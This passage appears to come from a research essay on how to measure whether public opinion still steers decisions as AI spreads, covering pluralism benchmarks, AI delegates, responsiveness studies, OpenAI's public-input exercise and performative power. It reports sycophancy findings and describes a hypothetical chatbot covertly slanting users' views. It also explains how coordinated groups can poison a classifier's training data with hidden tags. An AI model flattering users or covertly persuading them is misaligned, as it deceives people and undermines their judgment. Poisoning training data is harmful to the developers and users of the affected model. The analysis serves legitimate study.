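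The same project includes such a benchmark. Spangher and colleagues asked models to comment on 558 sets of proposed rules and compared their comments with those people had written. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a human one. The models rarely opposed a proposal outright. GPT-5-mini did so in 5.1% of its claims, compared with 30.4% of human claims. Most models agreed least with labor unions, partly because three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety and only 6% of the models' did. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of commenter raised the share of human claims it covered, mostly because it then wrote several times as many claims.

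If agencies stopped reading comments, the benchmark scores would stay the same, but the rate at which agencies adopt commenters' wording would probably fall. If an agency instead replaced the comments with a model's account of public opinion, a low score would be a warning. The model would then be the agency's sensor, and Chin and colleagues list distortion, bias and delay among the ways the sensing part of a control loop can fail. A good score would show only that the sensor worked, since the agency could still ignore the model's account.

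The benchmark asks models to invent comments, whereas agencies use AI to analyse comments that people have already sent. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) is closer to that use. It tested a workflow for analysing public opinion, which recovered many of the main themes in reports by human analysts, but it also raises concerns about how representative the data was and how reliable the summaries were.

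### Models that vote or decide

Steerability would matter more directly if models acted on citizens' behalf. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) discusses software agents that express their owners' preferences on individual policies, so that citizens don't have to choose between parties' bundles of proposals. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests as one way to strengthen human influence.

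Suppose each resident has a delegate that votes yes or no on car-free streets, and each delegate votes as its owner wants with probability q. If a share s of residents wants to expand, then

$$\text{share of votes for expansion} = qs + (1-q)(1-s) = (1-q) + (2q-1)s$$

When opinion moves by 10 points, the vote moves by 10 × (2q − 1) points, where q is steerability accuracy. This is 8 points at 90% accuracy, and at 50% the vote no longer depends on opinion. In this case, steerability accuracy affects how much choices change outcomes.

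High average accuracy can hide a reversed result. Suppose delegates vote on behalf of residents, 52% of whom want to keep current access and 48% of whom want to expand it. Every delegate for the residents who want expansion votes correctly, but one in ten of the other delegates votes the wrong way. The delegates are right almost 95% of the time, yet current access gets only 46.8% of the vote and loses. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* counts people's ability to switch between providers as a safeguard against manipulation, but residents would first have to discover the error. Even perfectly accurate delegates would give residents no influence if their votes weren't counted.

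The planning system is a model that makes the decision itself. Sorensen and colleagues say their definitions extend to actions, so researchers could in principle compare the system's decisions with residents' opinions. The distance between broad expansion everywhere and residents' opinions rises from 0.50 in year one, when opinion is split 50/30/20, to 0.80 in year two, when it is split 20/30/50. But the increase comes entirely from the change in opinion. If opinion had stayed the same, the distance would have been 0.50 under both the council and the planning system.

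A more promising approach is to change the residents' opinions in the planning system's input and run it again. Nobody can do this with a council, but a tester with access to the deployed system and its real inputs could do it with software. The procedure resembles a steerability test, with residents' wishes in place of the requested perspective. It would show whether the system's decisions depend on those wishes, and therefore whether the city's actions do, provided that the city carries the decisions out.

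Checking the system only on past decisions would be a weaker test. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how models and organisations weigh the factors in a decision. In one domain, models that weighed them very differently were similarly accurate. A planner could therefore match residents' decisions in every recorded case and still decide differently from them in a new one.

### Narrower opinions

The argument also takes people's opinions as given, but steering includes forming and revising goals, which models may affect. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues define collective self-determination as a society's capacity to form shared judgments and act on them through accountable institutions. They worry that if many people rely on a few similar models, they will encounter fewer ways of describing a problem. Rivals and critics also have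 less chance to challenge a chatbot's slant than a newspaper's, because conversations with chatbots are private.

Some evidence supports the mechanism. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an opinionated model shifted their own stated views towards the model's. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) reviews studies which found that AI assistance can make people's writing and ideas more alike. None of this shows that a whole public has stopped considering an option because of a model.

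If the range of views among residents did narrow, a chatbot's coverage score could rise, because coverage goes up when residents give up a view that the chatbot never mentioned. Updating a benchmark to keep up with public debate, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend, would then erase the evidence of the narrowing. To detect it, researchers would have to keep the old list of views and compare both the chatbot and the public with that list.

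A match score can also fail to detect sycophancy. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a model can look pluralistic across all its users while simply agreeing with each of them. If every resident tells the chatbot their view on car-free streets and it agrees every time, its answers across the city split exactly as residents do. The distance is then 0, even though no resident has heard an opposing argument from it.

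Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a score for whether a model makes disagreement visible and changes its position for good reasons, not just because the user pushes back. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both models tended to move towards the user's view and did poorly at revising their positions for good reasons. This fits Mundada and colleagues' earlier finding that coverage falls when a prompt reveals the user's belief.

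*Who's in Charge?* (2026) also looked for lost influence, in a large set of real conversations with AI assistants, and counted people as disempowered partly to the extent that their beliefs about reality were inaccurate. It found that assistants wrote complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, and that users appeared to follow them word for word. Signs of potential disempowerment also became more common over time in user feedback data, though the reasons are uncertain. This is useful evidence about how individuals form their goals, but the city's planning system could take over decisions about the streets without changing any of these conversations.

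### Better deliberation

The most hopeful case for pluralism scores is that they reward models for improving public debate. Sorensen and colleagues argue that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. A resident who reads all three positions might bring better arguments to a public meeting, and residents who reason well together might more easily agree on a shared goal.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) tests whether language models can deliberate with one another, in 1,980 trials with groups of five model agents. The trials used 11 configurations of leading models from late 2025. The 12 topics came from real citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss a policy and make recommendations. In two thirds of the trials, the agents held a two-round discussion and answered a survey before and after it. In the rest, they answered the survey twice without a discussion,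 which gave a baseline.

The main measure was the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "drivers need access to the city centre", and rank several policies. For each pair of participants i and j, researchers calculate how strongly their ratings of considerations correlate, ρ(C), and how strongly their policy rankings correlate, ρ(P). With n pairs, the index is

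$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{(i,j)} \left|\rho(C_i,C_j) - \rho(P_i,P_j)\right|$$

The index is high when people agree about policy to the same extent as they agree about the considerations. Two residents with correlations of −0.8 on both would get a perfect 1, even though they disagree about almost everything. If their ratings of the considerations correlated at 0.6 but their rankings of the policies only at 0.1, they would get 0. People can therefore score high by sharing an understanding of what the dispute is about, without agreeing.

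| | Model groups | People |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion (0 to 4) | 2.939 | 2.980 |
| Gain in the index | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Diversity of views before discussion | about 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity after discussion | +0.26 to +0.37 | −1.21 |

The models' discussions were about as respectful and well justified as human ones, but the gain in shared reasoning was only around 30% as large. That gain required a prompt that spelled out how to deliberate, and its uncertainty range barely included zero. The gain was largest on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and negative on Swiss healthcare reform and a begging policy in Uppsala, Sweden. The models started out about a third as diverse as human groups. People's views moved closer together during discussion, while the models' views moved slightly apart.

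A follow-up pilot resembles an attempt to fix the problem by raising a pluralism score. Flechtner sorted real assembly members into five groups by opinion on each of three topics and gave each model agent one group's outlook. Diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index didn't improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, whereas people in the assemblies had come to agree more about both, especially the policies.

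This pattern is tentative because the pilot had only 60 discussions and two models. Its groups were also more polarised than a normal assembly by design. On one topic, the five outlooks came from 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, but each got one agent. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that adding viewpoints to a discussion automatically makes the group reason better.

It doesn't refute the hopeful case, because no people took part in the models' discussions. Flechtner accepts that models could help human deliberation as tools, for example by summarising information or suggesting considerations someone has missed. But Flechtner objects to treating a model as a participant whose reasoning counts in its own right.

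The closest evidence on human groups that Flechtner discusses is a 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues of the "Habermas Machine", a system that drafts statements meant to find common ground. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Flechtner replies that people can like a statement without having worked through their differences, and suggests testing such groups with the index. It is not yet known whether a model with a higher coverage score would raise a group's score on the index.

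Even if coverage were proven to improve debate, it would not measure influence. Residents could reason very well about streets that the planning system had already allocated and still have no influence over them. Flechtner makes a similar point about the index itself, calling it "silent on power".

### Correlation in practice

Pluralism scores might indirectly signal a loss of public influence if models became less representative whenever it occurred, much as a barometer helps predict rain because air pressure tends to fall beforehand. A government that no longer needed its citizens might well stop caring whether its chatbots represented them, or start using the chatbots to change their minds.

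A government that can ignore every opinion might also leave chatbots alone, since a model that lists those opinions is harmless to it. Fu and colleagues showed that developers can raise coverage directly through training, so a score can improve without any change in how a country makes decisions. Once developers treat the score as a target, any natural link between the score and the country's decision-making is likely to weaken.

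Comparing countries could produce a misleading correlation between match scores and democracy. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested matched opinion best in countries that are mostly democracies, but perhaps only because developers train models on so much text from those countries. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that structural inequality often shapes recorded opinions. If people without power have learned to expect little, a survey will record those low expectations, and a model that reproduces them will score well.

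Higher pluralism scores could even accompany a loss of collective influence. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how public participation depends on effort: writing to an agency takes time, which keeps the number of letters low enough for officials to read. Suppose every resident gets a perfectly steerable assistant that writes an original, well-argued letter in seconds. The council might receive 100,000 sincere letters and start filtering them or stop reading them. Residents would have lost influence without any fraud or model misbehavior, partly because their assistants were so good at expressing their views.

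OvertonBench, OpinionQA and STEER-BENCH contain no record of what any government did, so their results can't show which of these patterns is most common. To find out, researchers would need to repeatedly score the models a public uses and independently measure that public's influence during the same period.

### What the scores are for

The researchers who built these scores didn't set out to measure power, so it would be unfair to blame them for not measuring it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues call their scores "situated measures, not universal truths". *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) separates pluralistic alignment, which preserves disagreement, from collective and democratic alignment, which concerns the legitimacy of decisions that have to settle on one answer.

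The risk is in how other people read the scores. Poole-Dayan and colleagues motivate their benchmark partly by the danger that models will distort democratic debate, so a city official could easily take a high score as a sign of democratic health. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on AI and public space, argues that street metrics also determine what counts as evidence and which disagreements become visible. If the council put its chatbot's 100% score on a public dashboard, that official number would count against residents who complained that nobody listened to them.

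### Which scores could give early warning

Each score could still help to detect one way of losing influence, if researchers collected it under the right conditions:

| Score | Possible warning | Conditions | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | People stop considering some options | Many people rely on the model; testers keep an old list of views and use prompts that reveal users' beliefs | Models can shift users' views, but no study here links coverage to what a public considers |
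| Match | Officials get a distorted picture of public opinion | Officials rely on the model to learn what people want, and act on it | Models misrepresent commenters, and agencies adopt comments, but *DOCKET* measures the two separately |
| Steerability | Delegates misstate people's choices | Delegates cast votes that count; testers report errors for each group | Results from benchmarks, not from real votes |
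| Output diversity | People's arguments become more alike | Testers measure what people write as well as what models write | AI assistance can make writing and ideas more alike |

Coverage is the best candidate for an early warning, because people usually consider their options before they press an institution to act. A fall in coverage, measured against an old list of views, could come years before any decision went wrong. The fall could also be harmless, since people sometimes drop an option after learning it was a bad one.

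Match and steerability would register a loss of collective influence only once models had taken over part of the channel between the public and its institutions. The most useful test would then cover the whole channel, not just the model, by changing what people want, or waiting for it to change, and checking whether decisions follow. Kulveit and colleagues list a similar measure among possible political indicators, alongside the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in forming policy. They propose tracking how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, which would require data on what governments do as well as on what models write.

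## Measuring whether outcomes respond to what people want

Political scientists have compared what governments do with what citizens want since at least the 1960s. Their two main measures are congruence, which is agreement between an outcome and majority opinion at one moment, and responsiveness, which is how much outcomes change because opinion changes. A government can do well on one and badly on the other, and only responsiveness has much chance of passing the detection test.

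### Distance and slope

Matsusaka (2025) traces congruence to the political scientist Christopher Achen, who in 1978 measured the gap between legislators' actions and what their constituents wanted. When a policy either passes or fails, congruence is the share of decisions that match the majority's view.

Responsiveness is a slope. Researchers take many proposals, find out what share of people supports each one, and fit a line:

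$$\text{Policy} = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{Preferences} + e$$

Here β is the responsiveness, α shows whether the government does more or less than people want overall, and e is everything else that affects the decision. If a council adopts 20% of the proposals that 20% of residents support and 80% of the proposals that 80% support, adoption rises by 60 percentage points as support rises by 60, so β is 1. If the council adopts half of the proposals at every level of support, β is 0.

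Four invented councils show how far the measures can come apart:

| Council | Support for its proposals | Share adopted | Slope | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows opinion | Half at 20%, half at 80% | 20% and 80% | 1 | 80% |
| Ignores opinion | Half at 20%, half at 80% | 50% and 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Adopts nothing | Nine in ten at 20%, one in ten at 80% | 0% and 0% | 0 | 90% |
| Wants more than a majority | Half at 60%, half at 80% | 20% and 40% | 1 | 30% |

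The third council has the best congruence in the table, although it ignores what residents want and rejects every proposal. Most of its proposals are unpopular, so rejecting them all usually matches the majority's preference. The fourth council is as responsive as the first but turns down most of what residents want, because its α is −0.4. The slope β would also identify a council that does the opposite of what residents ask, because it would be negative.

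American states seem to resemble the fourth council. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated support in each state for 39 policies, on subjects from abortion to education. Policy on an issue was highly responsive to opinion on that issue, but it matched what the majority wanted only half the time. A reader who saw only the second result might conclude that state governments ignore voters.

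Congruence also depends on which decisions researchers count. Matsusaka (2024) studied 32 laws from nine states. In each case, citizens had collected enough signatures to force a public vote on whether to keep the law. Legislators had sided with the majority in their district in 66% of 4,094 votes, but laws that provoke a petition are not a typical sample of legislation.

### Gilens and Page

In the best-known study of responsiveness, Martin Gilens examined whose opinions matter. He collected survey results on 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. For each one, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

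Policies with more support were more likely to be adopted, whichever group's support was measured, though the relationship was stronger for the affluent (a coefficient of 0.49, compared with 0.31 for the poorest group). But the groups mostly wanted the same things. Support among the affluent correlated at 0.94 with support in the middle-income group and at 0.84 with support in the poorest group, so a government that responded only to the affluent would seem to respond to everyone.

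Gilens dealt with this by examining only proposals on which two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Policy on those proposals still followed the preferences of the affluent but had almost no relationship to what poor or middle-income people wanted. Gilens and Benjamin Page then included the preferences of median earners, the affluent and organised interest groups in a single statistical model in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). The coefficients were 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for median earners, which is indistinguishable from zero.

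These findings became famous beyond political science. Their most persistent critic, Enns, counts more than 8,250 academic works that cite the research and 26 *New York Times* articles that refer to it (*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, 2026).

### Getting what someone richer wants

Enns's first objection, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), is that the middle class usually gets its way regardless. Enns found that even where the middle and the affluent disagree, policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent. This is possible because two groups can differ by 15 points on every proposal and still like the same ones best.

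Enns uses the term "coincidental representation" for cases where a group gets what it wants only because a more powerful group wants it too. In Brian Barry's terms, the middle class would be lucky rather than decisive.

In his response, *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens argued that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data. If the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 policies would have turned out differently in more than two decades.

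A count of twenty suggests that American policy suited the middle class fairly well, but it is much less reassuring about whether the middle class could steer that policy. If the middle class got what it wanted only because the affluent wanted the same things, the count would stay low while the two groups agreed and could rise quickly once they stopped. Gilens and Enns both accept that democracy by coincidence can be worrying for this reason, and they disagree mainly about how much of it there is.

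The second objection, from 2026, is more damaging to the original result. Enns argues that looking only at proposals with a gap between rich and poor creates Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. Here is a made-up example with four kinds of proposal:

| Who likes it more | Low-income support | Affluent support | Chance of adoption |
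|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Low-income people | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Low-income people | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Within the first two rows, and within the last two, adoption rises by 10 points when either group's support rises by 20, so both groups have a slope of 0.5. But if we fit one line through all four rows, the slope for the affluent is still 0.5 and the slope for low-income people is exactly 0.

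The numbers also don't establish that low-income people had influence all along and the method failed to detect it, because they fit two different governments equally well. The first responds only to the affluent, and a proposal's chance of adoption is 15 points plus half of affluent support. The second gives both groups the same weight, and the chance of adoption is a quarter of each group's support, plus 20 points for the kind of proposal the affluent prefer or 10 points for the other kind, perhaps because the kind the affluent prefer is cheaper to carry out.

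Enns similarly argues that the real data can't show whether policy responds more to one income group than another. Looking at the public as a whole, he finds that policy change follows its preferences, even after accounting for interest groups. Several other studies found roughly equal responsiveness across income groups. Brunner, Ross and Washington (2013), for example, compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how rich and poor neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals, and did not find that lower income meant less representation.

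None of this evidence measures the influence of billionaires. The "affluent" in Gilens's data had a family income of about $155,000 in 2022 money. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn that much. In the gradual disempowerment story, the people with leverage over the city's council are the owners of the data centres, and pollsters very rarely interview enough people like that to calculate a slope.

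### Would either measure notice the planning system?

If residents' opinions stay the same, the city's automated planning system gives them the same streets as the old council did. The congruence between opinions and outcomes doesn't change, so congruence fails the detection test.

A slope can change even when nobody's opinion does, because researchers calculate it across many proposals at one time. Suppose the city decides on a hundred street schemes a year, with support ranging from 20% to 80%. Popular schemes were more likely to go ahead under the old council, but under the planning system cheap ones are. Even if residents' views on all hundred schemes stay the same, the slope drops towards 0 unless the popular schemes also happen to be the cheap ones.

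So responsiveness passes the test in the ordinary case, but it fails where the new decision-maker shares residents' tastes. If both like cheap schemes, the slope could stay at 1 while residents lose all influence, which is another case of coincidental representation. An observed slope is a correlation, but the definition of responsiveness requires outcomes to change *because* opinion changes. To test for that, researchers need something that changes opinion without also changing what the decision-maker wants. A scheme that turned out to be noisy would do, provided the noise didn't affect repair costs.

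The other problem is that this kind of measurement is slow. Gilens had about 80 proposals a year for a country of hundreds of millions of people, and had to wait four years to see whether each was adopted. If a government stopped responding to public opinion, an analyst who started collecting such data that day would probably need most of a decade to be confident that it had.

Historical comparisons could provide evidence sooner. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, compares a government that lives off AI revenue with rentier states, which live off oil and need little from their citizens' work. Most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman do not live in abject poverty, as the paper says they do, and this makes the comparison more useful. A state with enough oil money can keep its citizens comfortable whether or not it responds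 to them, so a survey of satisfaction would not show whether it does. If dependence on citizens produces responsiveness, slopes should be lower in rentier states than in similar countries that tax wages. They may not be zero, since Enns cites research showing that even authoritarian regimes take public opinion into account.

### OpenAI asks the public

AI developers also make decisions that affect many people, such as what a chatbot will write about politics or sex. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The company's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to revise the Spec with help from the public.

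OpenAI recruited about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because reasonable people might disagree about the best answer. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec.

To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI gave the document to its own model GPT-5 Thinking and had it rank the same answers. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

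OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted new rules, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the rules, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

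OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others to later work, and setting others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It sorted them into clarifications, which the existing principles already supported, and changes to the principles. It also warned that proposals to change rules higher in the document's hierarchy were less likely to succeed. The reviewers considered dangers that participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as mass political persuasion aimed at individuals. In another of OpenAI's examples, people judged answers about erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot.

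Those are sensible reasons to overrule a survey. They also mean that participants had the most say where they and OpenAI already nearly agreed.

The 80% figure is a shaky measure of congruence. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 Thinking had learned from data on human preferences, so it might interpret a vague rule in the way most people would like. The figure also fails the detection test, because it would still have been 80% if OpenAI had discarded the proposals.

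The adopted changes are better evidence of influence. To estimate a slope from them, we would need a list of all the proposals, the share of participants who supported each, and OpenAI's decision on each. Software produced some of the proposals from the rankings, and OpenAI has released its dataset, so a researcher could test that step experimentally by reversing some of the rankings, running similar software, and checking whether the proposals change. Nobody can rerun the internal review this way. OpenAI also never asked participants whether the final wording was what they had meant.

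OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such public feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. One exercise with 1,000 people falls well short of that, and OpenAI more or less acknowledges this by calling the work an early-stage experiment. The exercise resembles the dictator who surveys residents and follows the results for as long as it suits him, because participants had no right to be heard again.

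### Steering a model through its data

Users can also influence a model when its developer hasn't asked for their input. Many companies train models on data from their users, so a group of users who coordinate changes to their data can change what the model learns. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action.

*Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of job applicants whose CVs software sorts by skill. A group of applicants agrees to add the same unusual formatting tag and the label "Python developer" to their CVs. If the software learns to associate the two, it will classify anyone who uses the tag as a Python developer.

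How many people does this take? Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, review a theorem that gives a minimum rate of success. If α is the share of users who take part, ξ is how often the tag would appear without them, and S(α) is the probability that the trick works, then

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi$$

The theorem assumes that participants can change the content and the labels, and that the company trains the best possible classifier on the data it gets. A group's success depends on how rare the tag is. If the tag appears in one in a thousand ordinary CVs, a group made up of 1% of users succeeds at least 90% of the time.

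Solanki and colleagues define the critical mass as the smallest share of users that reaches a chosen level of success, S\*. Rearranging the formula gives a share that is always large enough:

$$\alpha = \frac{\xi}{\xi + 1 - S^*}$$

For 90% success, this comes to about 0.1% of users if the tag appears in one CV in ten thousand, 1% if in one in a thousand, and 9% if in one in a hundred. A small group can have a large effect if it picks a signal that nobody else uses. Changing something common is much harder, because everyone else's data counteracts the group's.

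A group can succeed at fooling a classifier without its members getting jobs. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner link that success to earnings in a simple model where a platform promotes some products and promotion adds an amount β to a seller's revenue. The group's average gain is then at least S(α) × β, where S(α) is how often the trick works. If promotion is worth $100 a month and the trick works 90% of the time, members gain at least $90 a month on average. If promotion has no effect on sales, they gain nothing, however completely they control the platform's model. Likewise, the city's residents could learn to steer the chatbot perfectly and still get no streets out of it unless the council acted on what it wrote.

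Some of this research uses less artificial methods than hidden tags. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes music fans who coordinate changes to their playlists so that a streaming service recommends certain songs. One altered playlist has little effect, but enough of them can shift the recommendations while leaving those of other users largely unchanged. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows how a group can use its own data to estimate its chances of success before anyone risks altering that data.

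The company can weaken the group's influence without meaning to. Solanki and colleagues studied differential privacy, a guarantee that no single person's data changes a model by much. Developers usually provide it by capping the effect of each example during training and adding random noise. Both steps also weaken a coordinated signal, and in tests on several datasets the groups had less success when the model was trained with differential privacy. The protection that stops a company from learning too much about each user therefore also makes it harder for users to push back together.

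### When groups disagree

A public rarely acts as one group. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025) imagine a city like the one with the car-free streets. The city uses software to recommend one climate measure for each neighbourhood, such as shade trees or cooling centres, based on neighbourhood records and residents' forum posts. Neighbourhood associations coordinate what they contribute to this data so that the software picks the measure they need. One association near the waterfront documents flooding with tests in people's houses and asks for rain gardens.

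Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, worked out what happens when several such groups act on the same system. For groups of equal size, there are three simple cases:

| The groups use | Effect |
|---|---|
| The same signal and the same goal | They count as one large group |
| Different signals | Each has only its own size to rely on |
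| The same signal and different goals | They destroy one another's guarantees |

In simulations with four groups that together made up 40% of users, the average guaranteed success was 0.97 when the groups were about the same size and all wanted the same thing. It fell to nearly zero when groups of similar size used the same signal for different goals. The researchers also trained real classifiers on altered data, including records from the US census, to check that the guarantees held. Out of 120 tests, they failed in two, both of which involved a simple type of model that didn't suit the data. (In many of the other tests, the guarantee was too weak to mean much.)

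*Sync or Sink* (2025) deals with a further difficulty, the mistakes group members make when they coordinate. A bigger group has more weight but may follow the plan less exactly.

If residents split 50/30/20 and each camp attaches its own demand to the same sort of forum post, the best classifier picks whichever demand appears most often. The largest organised camp gets its demand and the others get nothing, so a camp with good organisers can beat a larger one without them. Organising this way can give a camp influence, but nothing in the method gives residents equal shares of it, as Pettit's idea of control requires.

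Critical mass passes the detection test for influence over a model. If a developer stops training on its users' data, or caps the effect of each example, the share of users needed to shift the model rises. Users' opinions can stay the same, and so can the model's answers to ordinary requests, because only the group uses its signal. Researchers can measure critical mass by experiment instead of waiting years for governments to act. But it measures people's influence over one company's model, which could grow while their government stops responding to them.

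### When the system shapes the opinion

All the measures so far take people's wishes as the starting point. The slope could be 1 whether the council followed residents or residents came to favor whatever the council had planned. In the city, the planning system might decide on broad expansion, and the chatbot might then persuade residents to like it. A survey afterwards would show complete agreement between the council and residents.

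Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a company can change the people who use its system. Let z(u) be some fact about person u, such as how long they spend watching a certain kind of video, and let z_f(u) be what it would have been if the company had taken action f. Then

$$P = \max_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} d\big(z(u),\, z_f(u)\big)$$

where n is the number of users and d is the expected distance between the two values.

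Performative power is the average change in people's behaviour under whichever of the company's available actions would change it most. The company has this power even if it never takes that action, so the measure is attractive for studying unused power, although someone still has to find out what the action would do. Testing any one action gives a minimum for performative power, because the most effective action would change behaviour at least as much.

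Hardt and Mendler-Dünner work through an example with Google Search. Experiments found that moving the top result down the page could cost it up to 66% of its clicks. Suppose 80% of the search traffic to a shopping site comes from Google, and the site is in one of the top two positions for 70% of those visits. Allowing for a smaller effect in second place, Google can influence at least

$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.66 \approx 30\%$$

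of that traffic. In the theory, a monopoly has the most performative power, and tailoring its predictions to each person increases it. Two companies that offer perfectly interchangeable services have none, because users would simply switch.

Hardt and colleagues also distinguish between a company making its predictions more accurate by learning what people are like and doing so by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. The same distinction applies to scores that measure how closely a chatbot's answers match a survey. If a chatbot's answers are 0.30 away from residents' opinions one year and 0.10 away the next, its developer may have improved it, or residents' opinions may have moved towards its answers after a year of talking to it.

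### Covert and open persuasion

An estimate of a chatbot's power over opinion depends heavily on which action researchers test. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot that covertly argues against users' views on a street scheme whenever the subject comes up moves opinion by only 1 percentage point in two months. The same chatbot moves opinion by 20 points in a single conversation when it openly tries to persuade people.

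A researcher who tested only the covert slant would conclude that the company had almost no power over opinion. Performative power is based on the larger number because it measures the effect of the most effective action a company could take. If 40% of residents used the chatbot, the average change across the city would be at least 8 points, enough to turn a 46% minority into a 54% majority.

Performative power on its own fails the detection test, because the chatbot's ability to persuade residents stays the same when the council stops listening to them. But measuring it helps researchers judge how much to trust a slope. Where nobody involved in a decision has much power over opinion, a match between opinion and policy is reasonable evidence that the public had some influence, once coincidence is ruled out. Where the decision-maker also runs the system that people consult about the decision,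 the match is much weaker evidence, because the decision-maker may have shaped the opinion. Researchers would then want to know what residents thought before the chatbot first raised the plan with them, and whether the council's decisions follow those earlier opinions or the later ones.

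## Measuring which groups can decide an outcome

Estimating responsiveness requires data from years of decisions, and the estimate can be high merely because the people in charge share the public's tastes. Researchers can avoid both problems by studying how a group makes decisions. If a committee's rules let any three of its five members pass a street plan, we know before anyone votes who could force a result.

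This approach needs an account of what a group decision is. We can't always define what a group wants as what most of its members want, even when the group is small and sensible.

### Three judges and a contract

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses an example from legal scholarship in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

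| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. The defendant goes free if the judges vote directly on liability, but is liable if they vote on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, and then apply the law to the results. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group that follows the majority on every question may contradict itself, so to stay consistent it must sometimes overrule most of its members.

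A group that reasons from its majority judgments may even overrule all of its members. In another example, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each point, so a company that reasons from its majority judgments gives up the pay rise anyway.

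List and Pettit prove that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, counts all members equally and treats every question the same way. A political party faces this difficulty when it promises in January to lower taxes, promises in June to spend more on defence, and then votes in September on whether to cut all other spending. If the party holds itself to its earlier promises, it starts to behave like an agent with commitments of its own.

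The dilemma also affects who has power. Judges 1 and 2 can free the defendant if the court votes on liability, but if it votes on the two underlying questions, they can do so only if one of them misreports an opinion. Since the judges and their opinions are the same in both cases, whoever chooses the procedure determines the verdict.

Philosophers disagree about whether groups are really agents. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's view with an account, based on Michael Tomasello's work in developmental psychology, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* treats companies and AI systems as similar because both can be non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society. For measurement, it may be enough to know whether a group behaves like an agent.

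### Does the group behave like one agent?

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test of this kind in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. A group counts as a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a single rational agent with a goal. The prediction must also hold when somebody intervenes, for example by changing what the members want.

Anything, even a stone, could pass this test as perfectly rational if every outcome satisfied its supposed goal equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances.

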